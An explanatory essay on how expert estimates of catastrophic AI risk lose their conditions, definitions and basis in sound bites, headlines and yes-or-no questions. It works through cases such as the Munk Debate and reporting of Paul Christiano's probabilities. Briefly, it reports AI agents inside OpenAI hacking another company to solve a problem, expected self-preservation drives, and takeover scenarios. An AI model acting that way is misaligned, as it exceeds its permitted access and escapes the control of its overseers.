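# How expert answers about AI risk are shortened into clips, headlines and yes-or-no questions

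## What an expert answer about AI risk contains, and what a news item has room for

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes harm on a massive scale, such as mass deaths, human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control over systems more capable than people. The subject moved from specialist writing into general news after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In May 2023, many leading researchers signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. No such catastrophe has happened, so researchers can't use past cases to work out how likely one is. Their estimates differ and usually come with assumptions. Most people see these estimates shortened to a clip (a video extract, usually under a minute long), a figure in a headline, or a yes or no to whether AI is dangerous.

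Experts disagree widely about the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, who puts it at effectively zero. Such a figure is informally called a p(doom), a person's probability that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity. The two men may not be answering the same question, because a p(doom) on its own doesn't specify which catastrophe the speaker has in mind, by what date, or on what assumptions about the AI that people go on to build.

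### The five elements

Suppose a television interviewer asks a researcher how worried people should be, and the researcher replies, "If companies use today's methods to build AI that outperforms us at nearly everything by 2040, I'd say there's a fifty percent chance that we lose control of it for good within ten years. That's my own judgement, not a measurement." This invented answer is tidier than most real ones, but it contains everything a listener needs to understand the researcher's view.

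| Element | Words in the answer | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | "we lose control of it for good" | The event that the estimate is about |
| Time horizon | "within ten years" | The period that the estimate covers |
| Condition | "If companies use today's methods to build AI that outperforms us at nearly everything by 2040" | What the estimate assumes |
| Probability | "a fifty percent chance" | How likely the outcome is, given the condition |
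| Basis | "my own judgement, not a measurement" | Whether the number rests on measured frequencies, a model or personal judgement |

Changing any one of these can change what the number means. For instance, a researcher could think that losing control of AI for good is fairly likely but that extinction is much less likely. The basis for the number also matters. A 50% chance of heads is based on the long record of tossed coins, while the researcher's 50% is based on one person's reading of an unprecedented situation, and a colleague with the same information might say 5%.

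The condition causes the most trouble, because it involves some arithmetic that the listener has to do alone. The 50% in the answer is a conditional probability: it holds only in a world where companies have built the system. To find the researcher's overall probability, one also has to know how likely that world is. Say the researcher sees a 30% chance that companies build such a system by 2040. The chance that they build it and that humanity then loses control of it is

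0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15, or 15%.

The same researcher can therefore give both "50%" and "15%" without changing their mind. The 15% covers only this one route, and systems that companies build later or by other methods would add something to it. A headline that gives 50% as the overall chance more than triples the researcher's estimate. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and quote the 15% in a story about what happens once the system exists, which makes the researcher sound far less worried than they are.

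The overall figure can hide a disagreement. A second researcher might think the system is 75% likely to arrive and disaster only 20% likely if it does, and 0.75 × 0.20 also comes to 15%. In a newspaper, the two researchers would seem to agree. But if a company announced the system, the first researcher's estimate would rise to 50% and the second's to 20%.

Wording can make a number ambiguous even when all the elements are present. Take the sentence "there is a 10% chance that AI could kill everyone". Both "could" and "10%" express uncertainty, and it is unclear how they combine. The speaker may mean a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, or a 10% chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone. In the second case, if the speaker thinks an AI with that ability has a 20% chance of using it, the probability that everyone dies is 2%. Replacing "could" with "will" would remove the ambiguity. Leaving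 out the number makes things worse, since someone who puts the probability at 99% and someone who puts it at 0.1% can both sincerely say "AI could kill everyone".

### Agreement that a risk matters, and agreement on its size

News items often report what "experts" think as a group, which means combining many answers into one. An expert consensus is a view that nearly all the relevant experts accept, whereas an average can be calculated however much they disagree. If nine researchers put a risk at 1% and a tenth puts it at 91%, the mean is 10%, which none of them believes, while the median (the middle answer) is 1%. Reporting either number as the field's view would wrongly suggest that the experts agree.

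Experts can agree that a risk deserves attention without agreeing on how large it is, as Field's survey shows. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. They used a five-point scale to rate their agreement with nine statements, which Field had drawn from objections that AI researchers raised in earlier interviews.

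Among respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. The two figures add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both items, at least a fifth of them agreed with both. Industry respondents' average answers leaned toward agreement with both statements, at 3.71 and 3.57 out of 5. The two views are compatible, because a person can think that a 1% chance of catastrophe calls for serious work and also that newspapers write as if it were 30%. But a headline based on only one of these results would sound either alarmed or dismissive, and would omit the probability that respondents assigned to catastrophe.

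Responses to another of the nine statements show how an average can hide disagreement. Respondents judged whether artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, "is too far away to be worth worrying about". The mean answer was 2.98, almost exactly neutral, but 42% agreed, and safety researchers and academics leaned in opposite directions.

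Field found that experts' beliefs fell into two clusters, which helps explain why they disagree. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch off a system that misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Others saw AI as an agent that people may fail to control, and expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation. Much of the disagreement over p(doom) is therefore about which kind of AI to expect. The two groups are assigning probabilities to different futures, and comparing their figures does not reveal this.

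Field also suggests that some of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research, but the evidence for this is thinner. In the survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had heard only the name. It is the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. People who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it, so the worry may have come first. The survey included about ten safety researchers at most, and Field recruited most of them through the AI safety fellowship that funded it. Respondents' views barely changed after they read a short passage, in most cases a warning about advanced AI or technology in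 general, though a few minutes of reading is a weak test of how the wider literature might affect them.

### How television shortened speech

A sound bite is the stretch of uninterrupted speech by one person that a news item uses. Most evidence on its length comes from American election coverage. Hallin's 1992 essay *Sound Bite Democracy* put the average on the US networks at 8.9 seconds during the 1988 presidential campaign. Hallin's fuller study, cited in Rinke's *The Impact of Sound-Bite Journalism on Public Argument* (2016), put the 1968 average at 43 seconds. Rinke also cites later work showing that the average stayed at about 9 seconds from 1992 on. Adatto, who counted the candidates' speech separately, found a similar fall, from 42.3 seconds to 9.8.

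At 150 words a minute, an ordinary speaking pace, the invented answer above takes about 16 seconds, so it would have fitted easily into the average sound bite of 1968. Nine seconds is enough for only 22 or 23 words. An editor who wants the number and the event will probably start at "there's a fifty percent chance" and run to the end, which is 23 words. That cut keeps four of the five elements but loses the condition, so a researcher whose overall estimate is 15% appears on screen giving 50%. The meaning of "within ten years" changes too. In the full answer the ten years began when companies built the system, but now they seem to begin when the clip airs. A different cut, keeping only the admission that the figure is a personal judgement, would make the same researcher sound as if they were guessing.

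Hallin attributed the change to technology, politics and competition rather than to careless journalism. Editing technology improved, and television producers learned what held viewers' attention. After Vietnam and Watergate, reporters became less willing to pass on politicians' words untouched, and campaigns were packaging those words for television anyway. Then competition grew, and the networks came under pressure to make news profitable. Reporters began to treat a speaker's words as raw material for their own stories, and the share of election coverage that consisted of sound bites fell from 17.6% to 5.7%. Hallin thought the newer style was better in several respects. It was more analytical and often more interesting to watch, since some of the long sound bites of 1968 had been very dull.

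The effect of shortening a sound bite is harder to establish, and Rinke's study is one of the few attempts. Coders checked 1,559 statements of political opinion from evening television news in Germany, Russia and the United States in 2009 and 2010 for any supporting reason, however brief or vague. Each additional ten seconds raised the probability that a statement included a reason by about four percentage points on average. The effect was stronger for politicians and other outside speakers than for journalists. With 30 seconds, an outside speaker gave a reason more than 70% of the time, and a journalist only a little over 30%. Rinke's explanation is that a reason normally follows the claim it supports, so it is the first thing lost when time runs out.

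In an answer about AI risk, this mainly affects the basis, which tends to come last. The condition often comes first, as an "if" clause, and an editor looking for a strong opening can remove it just as easily. However, Rinke left out science and business stories, where much AI coverage would fall. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because editors may let speakers talk longer when they are giving a good reason.

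All these counts concern broadcast news and do not apply to clips on social platforms. There, a clip can circulate without the report it came from, and a ranking algorithm strongly influences who sees it. In *Hype vs. Doom*, Braun and Eckert describe a German workshop where journalists thought that algorithms did more than journalists' own news values to spread hype about AI. This impression comes from people who work with the platforms, and it doesn't show how long clips are or what they leave out.

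### What journalists who cover AI say about their work

Journalists say the difficulty comes mostly from limited time, limited knowledge and the need for a news event. For *Navigating the AI Hype*, Kuai (2025) interviewed 18 journalists at Chinese news organisations in 2024. They described their AI coverage as largely event-driven, prompted by a summit, a product launch, a new regulation or a case of misuse. Participants in the German workshop described the same habit and complained that it left little room for longer analysis. A probability estimate that a researcher has held for ten years therefore tends to reach the news through an event of this kind.

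One of Kuai's interviewees, who worked in new media at a national broadcaster, said that some experts at a forum would say AI was far from being a threat, others would say safety rules were urgent, and the newsroom could not tell who was right. It might then leave out some views, especially any that seemed radical or hard to verify. This removes the disagreement, and can easily remove the warning too. Several interviewees also said that they leaned towards the benefits of AI, in line with national policy. Eighteen interviews under one political system do not describe journalism in general, but there is evidence of a similar optimism in Canada. The research group Shaping AI, which studied Canadian newspapers from 2012 to 2021 and interviewed reporters, wrote in The Conversation that coverage praised AI's future capabilities and closely reflected business and government interests.

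Lack of knowledge is the other recurring complaint. *From Hype to Reality* (Fermiano and Goerg, 2025), a study for the Pulitzer Center, which supports journalism, surveyed 90 journalists in 32 countries about the barriers to in-depth reporting on AI in their regions. The most common answers were a lack of training (53%), a poor grasp of basic AI concepts (51%) and the apparent complexity of the subject (40%). Only half had ever written about AI, and all had volunteered to take part, so the percentages are a rough guide. Specialists were also scarce. *The Case for Journalism on AI* cites an estimate, made by May 2025, that about 20 journalists worldwide covered AI full-time and roughly 100 part-time.

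In *To Know Enough to Ask the Questions*, Betts compared what New Zealand journalists said with what their outlets printed. The eight she interviewed aimed to condense and simplify, and explained in detail only the points a story needed. Across 246 articles, 42.6% of references to an AI risk were written as if the reader already understood it, and only 28.7% explained how the harm would happen. Betts points out that climate reporters can turn to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for an agreed summary of the science. None of the eight mentioned a similar source for AI, and they relied on academics to tell them which risks mattered.

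Reporters who do know the subject face a different problem in deciding how often to bring up the worst case. *Why I'm having trouble covering AI*, from the technology newsletter Platformer, discusses whether a writer who takes doom seriously should mention it all the time or whether doing so only advertises AI companies' products, but reaches no firm conclusion.

The experts have complaints too. Fermiano and Goerg interviewed 12 of them, mainly people working on digital rights and AI governance, and several thought the press gave existential risk too much space at the expense of present harms such as biased systems. One recalled calls from journalists who knew they were supposed to be worried about some technology and wanted a quick account of why it was bad. A few said articles quoting a critical specialist often set up a "yes or no to AI" choice, with no discussion of trade-offs.

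## "Is it dangerous?": yes-or-no questions to presidents, debaters and readers

A yes-or-no answer about danger can't specify what might happen, when, under what conditions, how likely it is or what the judgment is based on. The person answering must also decide how likely a harm has to be before it counts as a danger, and usually doesn't state that threshold. Two people who both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% can give opposite answers, because one would never board a plane with a 2% chance of crashing and the other considers 2% unlikely.

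### Two questions at the White House

In late March 2023, more than a thousand people, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in an essay that the letter understated the problem and that the halt should be indefinite and worldwide.

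Peter Doocy of Fox News raised both at the White House press briefing on 30 March. According to the transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (American Presidency Project, 2023), he first said of the letter's signatories, "They want you guys to regulate it. Will you?" Jean-Pierre referred him to principles that the administration had published the previous October, and had nothing to announce. Doocy then told her that an expert had said that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" Reporters and Jean-Pierre laughed, and she told him that his delivery was "quite something". Doocy asked again, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" She replied, "All I can say is that there's a comprehensive process in place." He next asked whether President Biden worried that AI "could become self-aware". She said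 that the administration was taking the matter very seriously, and ended the exchange with "Thank you for the drama."

Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* printed Yudkowsky's own sentence in full, and it was more specific. He wrote that he and many other researchers expected everyone to die as "the most likely result" of building a superhumanly smart AI in anything like present circumstances. Doocy kept the outcome, changed "most likely" to "will", and replaced the condition with the absence of a pause. This was not a gross distortion, since Yudkowsky did want an indefinite halt and also called everyone's death the obvious thing that would happen. But leaving out "superhumanly smart" matters a good deal, because a viewer who knew AI only as ChatGPT could easily think that Yudkowsky expected the chatbots of 2023 to kill everyone, which does sound crazy. The question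 about self-awareness was even further from the warning, because a system wouldn't need to be self-aware to pursue a goal in ways that harm people.

Much of the coverage treated the exchange as comedy. Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling* described his questions as being about a "robot apocalypse", and Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks...*, for *The Independent*, also led with the laughter. People who shared Yudkowsky's fears watched the same clip with dismay. On a forum page devoted to his essay, *Pausing AI developments isn't enough. We need to shut it all down*, one commenter compared the exchange to *Don't Look Up*, a film in which politicians and television hosts brush aside a warning about a comet. A more hopeful comment there was that things were going a bit better than Yudkowsky had expected a month earlier. Fox News asked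 the National Security Council for the administration's view and had received no comment after more than 24 hours.

Five days after the briefing, on 4 April, Biden met his council of science and technology advisers to discuss AI. Reporters were present only for his opening remarks. As he finished, one called out, "Mr. President, do you think AI is dangerous?" Biden replied, "It remains to be seen. It could be," according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in Meeting with the President's Council of Advisors* (2023). The American Presidency Project's transcript also includes the next question, which was about the indictment of Donald Trump. Roll Call's *Joe Biden Meets With Science and Technology Advisors* (2023) timed the public part at 167 seconds, including five seconds of reporters' questions. The council then discussed AI's risks with Biden in private (Ambrose, *PCAST Briefs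 Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities*, 2023), so the public heard none of the experts' explanation.

"It could be" is compatible with almost any probability, and neither the reporter nor Biden said what the danger was. Biden's prepared remarks covered privacy, bias, disinformation and the effect of social media on young people's mental health, but not extinction or loss of control, which suggests that he had nearer harms in mind. "It remains to be seen" is a reasonable answer about those nearer harms, because people can observe the damage and correct it. It makes much less sense for human extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from the result. Anyone who had watched Doocy's exchange the week before could still have thought Biden was talking about the end of the world.

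Headline writers made Biden sound more worried than he had in his reply. *Biden warns of potential AI technology dangers* (2023), an Agence France-Presse story carried by SpaceDaily, began by reporting that it was still unclear whether AI was dangerous. *Biden warns tech execs that they must 'address the risks to society'* (Miller, 2023) also opened with the president's uncertainty, and the headline of VOA's *Biden Eyes AI Dangers* (2023) had the same slant. The editors had some grounds for this, as Biden had just told companies to make their products safe before releasing them. But "Biden unsure whether AI is dangerous" would have been at least as accurate and would have given readers nearly the opposite impression.

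### The Munk Debate vote

The Munk Debates are ticketed public debates, usually held in Toronto. The audience votes before and after each debate, and the side that gains support wins. The motion on 22 June 2023 was "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat." Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had helped lead the call for a pause, argued for it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it.

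At the start, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The organisers' page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), records a three-point swing against the motion and a win for the sceptics, LeCun and Mitchell. That puts final support at about 64%, so the sceptics won even though the audience still disagreed with them by nearly two to one. "AI sceptics win debate" and "Audience says AI is an existential threat" would both have been true headlines. The Canadian outlet The Hub chose something close to the second, adding that a few people "were persuaded otherwise".

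The swing is doubtful. The voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the organisers collected the second vote by email, and it is unclear how many people replied. A figure of 61% support circulated before the organisers settled on the smaller change. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* thought the shift might be within the margin of error. Uneven replies seem at least as likely an explanation, since the result could move by three points just because supporters of the motion were slightly less inclined to answer the email.

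A notice from Munk Debates (2023) made a different error when it stated that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions. The 3% is a net figure, the fall in support from 67% to 64%. Support would fall by that amount if 3% of the audience moved from yes to no and nobody moved the other way. It would also do so if 20% moved from yes to no and 17% from no to yes, in which case 37% changed their minds. If everyone voted both times, the share who switched could be anywhere from 3% to 69%, so the totals don't show whether the arguments changed few minds or changed many in both directions.

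Even with a perfect count, it would have been unclear what people were voting on. Rudyard Griffiths, the moderator, interviewed all four speakers beforehand for The Hub (2023), and described an existential risk as one that ends human civilisation or sets it back so far that it cannot recover. That definition is fairly clear about the outcome, but it doesn't specify how probable the outcome has to be before AI "poses" a threat, or over what period, and the speakers understood the matter differently.

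Tegmark told Griffiths that if people ever built AI vastly smarter than themselves, "we could, in principle, lose control over it and get wiped out". He described three ways this might happen. An AI might relentlessly pursue a goal that conflicts with human interests, a malicious person might use an obedient AI to kill as many people as possible, or companies, armies and governments might hand over so many decisions to AI to stay competitive that humans are neither needed nor in charge. LeCun called AI safety an engineering problem, like making jet engines reliable. He expected people to build advanced systems gradually and keep them under control, and said that if they couldn't make one safe, "we're just not going to build it".

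Tegmark's case starts from what could happen if people build such a system, while LeCun's depends on a prediction that they will not build an unsafe one. They also disagreed about much else, including how close such systems were and whether the systems would try to dominate anyone. But LeCun told Griffiths that today's kind of language model would be "intrinsically unsafe" if scaling it up led to human-level intelligence, which he doubted. His "no" was therefore conditional, but the ballot did not record the conditions. A voter who agreed with LeCun that careful engineers could make AI safe, but trusted companies less to be careful, might reasonably have voted yes.

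Some people who wanted the motion to pass thought its defenders should have emphasized this more. One LessWrong commenter advised debaters to explain at the outset that they had only a low bar to clear. Doing so might have changed the vote without changing anyone's estimate of the risk, since someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5% could vote no before hearing the explanation and yes afterward.

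A summary of the debate had given Bengio's probability of existential risk as 10% to 50%. In the same discussion, someone, evidently Bengio, explained in a reply that the range was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom knew little about AI safety. The show of hands had not covered the chance that such AI would destroy humanity.

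### President Trump's answers in autumn 2026

Donald Trump's replies on AI over about two months in 2026 were firmer than Biden's, and harder to reconcile with one another. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, September 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, November 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, November 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

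A reader who saw only the September story would take Trump for a complete sceptic, while one who saw only "I don't mind guardrails" might think he had come round to regulation. Strictly speaking, the statements are compatible. "Hoax" was about extinction, while guardrails could be aimed at fraud or hacking, and a president can accept light rules and oppose strict ones. But the tone did change. "Hoax" implies that the people giving the warning are dishonest, which goes well beyond calling a catastrophe unlikely and leaves little reason to discuss managing the risk.

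The November quotation about guardrails also shows that a politician's answer can lose its condition, just as a researcher's can. It sounds like consent without the proviso about China, but the full answer commits Trump to very little, because nearly any rule that slows American companies could be said to help their Chinese competitors. To find out what he was agreeing to, someone would have to ask how large a Chinese lead he would tolerate or which guardrails he had in mind.

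### Headlines phrased as questions

In September 2026, two large American news organisations put the question to their own audiences. For *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?*, CBS News says its correspondent David Pogue interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, Geoffrey Hinton and Alex Turner about the risks of AI that teaches itself to become smarter. The published summary doesn't answer yes or no, but describes a discussion of whether people should take recent warnings seriously, which is a much easier question. Someone who thinks AI has a 3% chance of killing everyone would probably answer no to the headline and yes to the question in the summary, and both answers are sensible, but only the no is a reply to the headline.

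The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* includes a number, which makes it look more exact. Taken literally, the question would get a no both from someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and from someone who puts it at 50%. It is also ambiguous, as phrases that combine a "10% chance" with "could" usually are.

The figure came from Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at the AI company Anthropic and had estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction within the next decade. In the key points above the article, this became an estimate by "AI safety researchers" that covered "this decade". Another researcher quoted in the piece had said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but had given no probability. The summary seems to have combined Hubinger's number with the other researcher's deadline. Hubinger's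 ten years run to about 2036, while "this decade" has only about four years left, so the key points make the risk look far more immediate.

The article explains how a catastrophe might come about but doesn't say whether 10% is right. For the worried side, it describes AI agents that take dangerous or illegal steps towards the goals people set them, and cites a recent case in which hundreds of agents inside OpenAI hacked another company to solve a problem. It also quotes David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit working on large-scale AI risks and wants AI development to stop. Optimists reply that people have adapted to earlier threats, from nuclear power to the Y2K computer bug, and that even a very capable AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world. Some cynics add that the big companies talk up the danger to attract regulation that would keep out smaller rivals.

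These arguments help a reader judge whether the risk is large or small, but not whether it is 10% rather than 1% or 30%, and the article doesn't explain how Hubinger arrived at the figure. It would be unfair to expect the newspaper to settle the question, since public estimates range from Hinton's 10% to the "0 per cent" given by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. But the newspaper could have asked where Hubinger's number came from and whether other researchers shared it. With those questions in the headline, the article would have contained an answer.

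### A reassuring answer before an earthquake

The White House reporters and headline writers mostly started from alarming claims. A well-known case of the opposite error preceded the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy. Small tremors had shaken the area for months, and a local man's predictions of a large earthquake had frightened residents. On 31 March, officials and scientists from the national commission on major risks met in the city. According to the minutes, they thought a major earthquake was unlikely in the near future but could not be ruled out.

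Residents saw a simpler message on television. In an interview recorded before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency, said scientists had told him there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. When the interviewer suggested that people should relax with a glass of wine, he agreed and recommended a local red. The energy argument was wrong, because a series of small earthquakes slightly raises the chance of a large one, though that chance usually remains low.

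The earthquake struck early on 6 April and killed more than 300 people. Relatives later testified that some of the dead had stayed indoors that night because of the official reassurance, although their families had traditionally gone outside after strong tremors. In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence, and Italy's highest court upheld that result in 2015.

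"Unlikely, but we can't rule it out" would have been true and taken only a few seconds to say. Unlike "no danger", it would have let residents decide for themselves whether avoiding a small risk was worth a cold night outdoors. The comparison with AI is limited, because seismologists have long records of earthquakes to draw on and the people of L'Aquila had a simple way to reduce their risk.

### When a blunt question is useful

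The case for asking an official "is it dangerous?" is that officials often prefer not to say. Biden's eight words told the public little, but without the shouted question the public would have had no direct answer, since the experts' discussion was private. A plain answer also gives people something to hold a politician to. People could notice that Trump's talk of guardrails was a change because he had said "hoax" two months earlier. And many decisions have two options, because a president signs a bill or doesn't, and a family in L'Aquila sleeps indoors or outside. Officials who can always say that the answer is uncertain may never have to explain which option they prefer.

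A blunt question doesn't reliably get an official to commit to an answer. Jean-Pierre referred to a "comprehensive process" five times when Doocy asked her about AI. It became easier for her to treat the exchange as a joke as Doocy made the claim sound more extreme. When an official does commit, as De Bernardinis did, the pressure to answer briefly can lead to a false answer. A qualified yes is also politically risky. A president who said "yes, there is a small chance that this kills everyone" could expect to see the warning in headlines without the word "small".

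Doocy's first question, "Will you?", was the best suited to a yes or no because it was about regulation, which the administration could decide. "Yes", "no" or "not yet" would each have been a complete answer. Jean-Pierre didn't give one, which was informative, and Fox News reported it as such. A question about danger needs different wording, but it needn't be longer. "What's the worst AI could do, and how likely is that?" takes about five seconds to say, as long as reporters had with Biden on 4 April.

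## Forecasts that lose their conditions: Matt Clifford, Paul Christiano and later examples

When an interviewer asks an expert how likely a catastrophe is, the answer usually includes a condition. The condition may be about engineering, such as "once AI reaches human level", or about policy, such as "unless governments regulate it". A report that omits an engineering condition can make the danger seem nearer than the speaker thinks. Omitting a policy condition does more harm, because the speaker was usually recommending something and the audience hears only that disaster is coming.

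### Matt Clifford's "two years"

On 5 June 2023 Matt Clifford, who was advising the British prime minister Rishi Sunak on a new AI taskforce, gave an interview to TalkTV. The Irish Times' *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023), an agency report, quotes it at length. When asked for the percentage chance that AI would wipe out humanity, he replied, "I think it is not zero." He then returned to his near-term worries, biological weapons and cyberattacks, which he said "could kill many humans – not all humans", given where he expected AI models to be in two years.

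Clifford also used the two-year figure as a deadline for policymakers, saying that "if we don't start to think about now how to regulate", there would be very powerful systems in two years. The figure also came up as a forecast of when computers might surpass human intelligence, which he placed at the "bullish end of the spectrum", meaning among the fastest forecasts.

Editors picked different parts of this. The Irish Times' headline was about weapons, and so was LBC radio's, *AI could become powerful enough to create weapons and 'kill many humans'* (McShane, 2023). The National (2023), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, included "without regulation" in the title used in its web address. RNA News' *AI could outwit humans in two years, says UK government adviser* and Mugglehead's *AI may outsmart people within two years, predicts U.K. government advisor* led with machines overtaking people. The picture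 caption above Hindhaugh's (2023) article in Euro Weekly News was about extinction.

| Report | Wording | Outcome | Time horizon | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Irish Times | "could help produce killer weapons within two years" | Kept | Kept | Left out |
| McShane | "'kill many humans' in as little as two years" | Kept | Kept | Left out |
| The National | "could kill many humans in two years without regulation" | Kept | Kept | Kept |
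| RNA News | "could outwit humans in two years" | Changed to AI outwitting people | Kept, without "bullish" | Left out |
| Mugglehead | "may outsmart people within two years" | Changed to AI outwitting people | Kept, without "bullish" | Left out |
| Hindhaugh (caption) | "AI could wipe out humans" | Changed to extinction | Left out | Left out |

None of these wordings included a probability or a basis for the forecast. Clifford himself had put no number on mass deaths, and he had offered little basis, only an expectation about how fast models would improve and a claim that people could already use AI to devise biological weapons.

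The National kept Clifford's condition in two words but attached them to a slightly different claim. His "if" had introduced a warning about powerful systems, and he mentioned the deaths separately. The shortening seems fair, because he was arguing for regulation and said that nobody yet knew how to control such models. The headlines about outwitting people were less fair. Clifford had described two years as one of the fastest forecasts around, and Mugglehead's headline made it his own prediction. The caption on Hindhaugh's article was consistent with Clifford's "not zero" answer about extinction, but it left out his warning about a nearer danger, weapons that kill many people but not everyone.

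One error understated the risk. Verdict reported that Clifford saw a "zero" percentage chance of AI wiping out humanity. Dropping the word "not" turned his refusal to rule out extinction into a guarantee against it. The same article also overstated the risk by warning that society might have just two years to save the world.

Clifford then said that the headlines about AI killing many humans within two years did not reflect his views, the engineering body IET reported. In a Twitter post quoted by Verdict, he wrote that the risks were real but that there was "a wide range of views and a lot of nuance here". The correction was weak because "kill many humans" was his own phrase, and a reader of the post could not tell whether he objected to the date, the missing condition or the general tone. He could have written that AI might help someone build a terrible weapon by 2025 if governments did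 nothing, which editors could have printed.

### One podcast and three probabilities

In April 2023 Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models (getting them to do what their developers intend), spoke for nearly two hours on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless. In the chapter list for the episode, *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano* (2023), the section "Percentage Likelihood of Death by AI" lasts about two minutes. Journalists later used two of his remarks. He saw "something like a 10-20% chance of AI takeover" with many or most humans dead. He also said that, overall, there was maybe "a 50/50 chance of doom" shortly after AI systems reach human level.

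Christiano's smaller figure, 10–20%, was for a takeover that kills a great many people. His larger figure, 50%, was for "doom", which he left undefined, though the word "overall" suggests that it included other disasters. Bankless summed up his answer as 10–20%, and Al-Sibai used the top of that range in *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*. Business Insider put the 50% figure in its headline, *Ex-OpenAI researcher says there's a 50% chance* (2023), and the smaller one in the summary points underneath.

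The Independent's *ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'* (Cuthbertson, 2023) mentioned human-level AI only in the body of the article. The "ChatGPT creator" was Christiano, who had left OpenAI in 2021, the year before it released ChatGPT. Ghanaian Times' *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* also gave the 50% without its condition in the headline, but included the condition in the line below. Fortune (2023) opened with a "non-zero chance" that AI could take control of humanity or annihilate it, a phrase that describes one in a million as accurately as 50%.

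Christiano posted *My views on "doom"* on 27 April, before The Independent and Business Insider published their articles on 3 May. He explained that people had misinterpreted numbers he gave on a podcast. In the post, he defines "powerful AI" as AI that makes human labour obsolete and "most humans" as more than half.

| Outcome | Christiano's probability |
|---|---|
| **AI takeover** | **22%** |
| By AI systems that humans build | 15% |
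| Later, by smarter AI that those systems build | 7% |
| **Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI** | **20%** |
| Because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| For other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| **Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within 10 years of powerful AI** | **46%** |
| Through an AI takeover | 22% |
| Through extinction without a takeover | 9% |
| In some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |

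The three figures in bold overlap, so adding them together would count some futures twice. The one closest to the headlines, 46%, covers much more than death. About a third of it is futures in which AI neither takes over nor kills most people, but humanity, for example, drives itself crazy or makes commitments it can't undo. For a reader who took "doom" to mean that most people die, the relevant figure was 20%. The figure for most people dying because of an AI takeover, which is closer to what people imagine from films, was 11%, less than a quarter of the one in the headlines.

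The missing definition mattered more here than the missing condition. Someone who is nearly sure that companies will build human-level AI can drop "once AI reaches human level" without changing the probability much, though it does change the date. But the table also had a hidden condition. Christiano told a commenter that his estimates assumed people would do their best to prevent a disaster. He put the chance of a takeover by human-built systems at about 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid one, up from 15%. He also doubted that "no effort" was a coherent scenario, since even companies that care only about making a good product would do some safety work. Christiano had therefore given two quite different estimates of about 50%, and readers who saw only the number in a headline couldn't tell which one it was.

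Christiano warned readers to treat the percentages as having "0.5 significant figures", a joking way of saying they were too rough to tell 40% from 50%. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything new. Only the 15% estimate was related to his day job, and he advised people not to defer even to that. With estimates this rough, rounding 46% to 50% was harmless, but the headlines were wrong not to make clear what the 50% was a chance of.

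### The footnote and the coin flip

Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation on 9 September 2026, a day after the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". If people built superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, "without more robust alignment", he expected them to lose control of it permanently. The next sentence was, "If that happens then most people could die."

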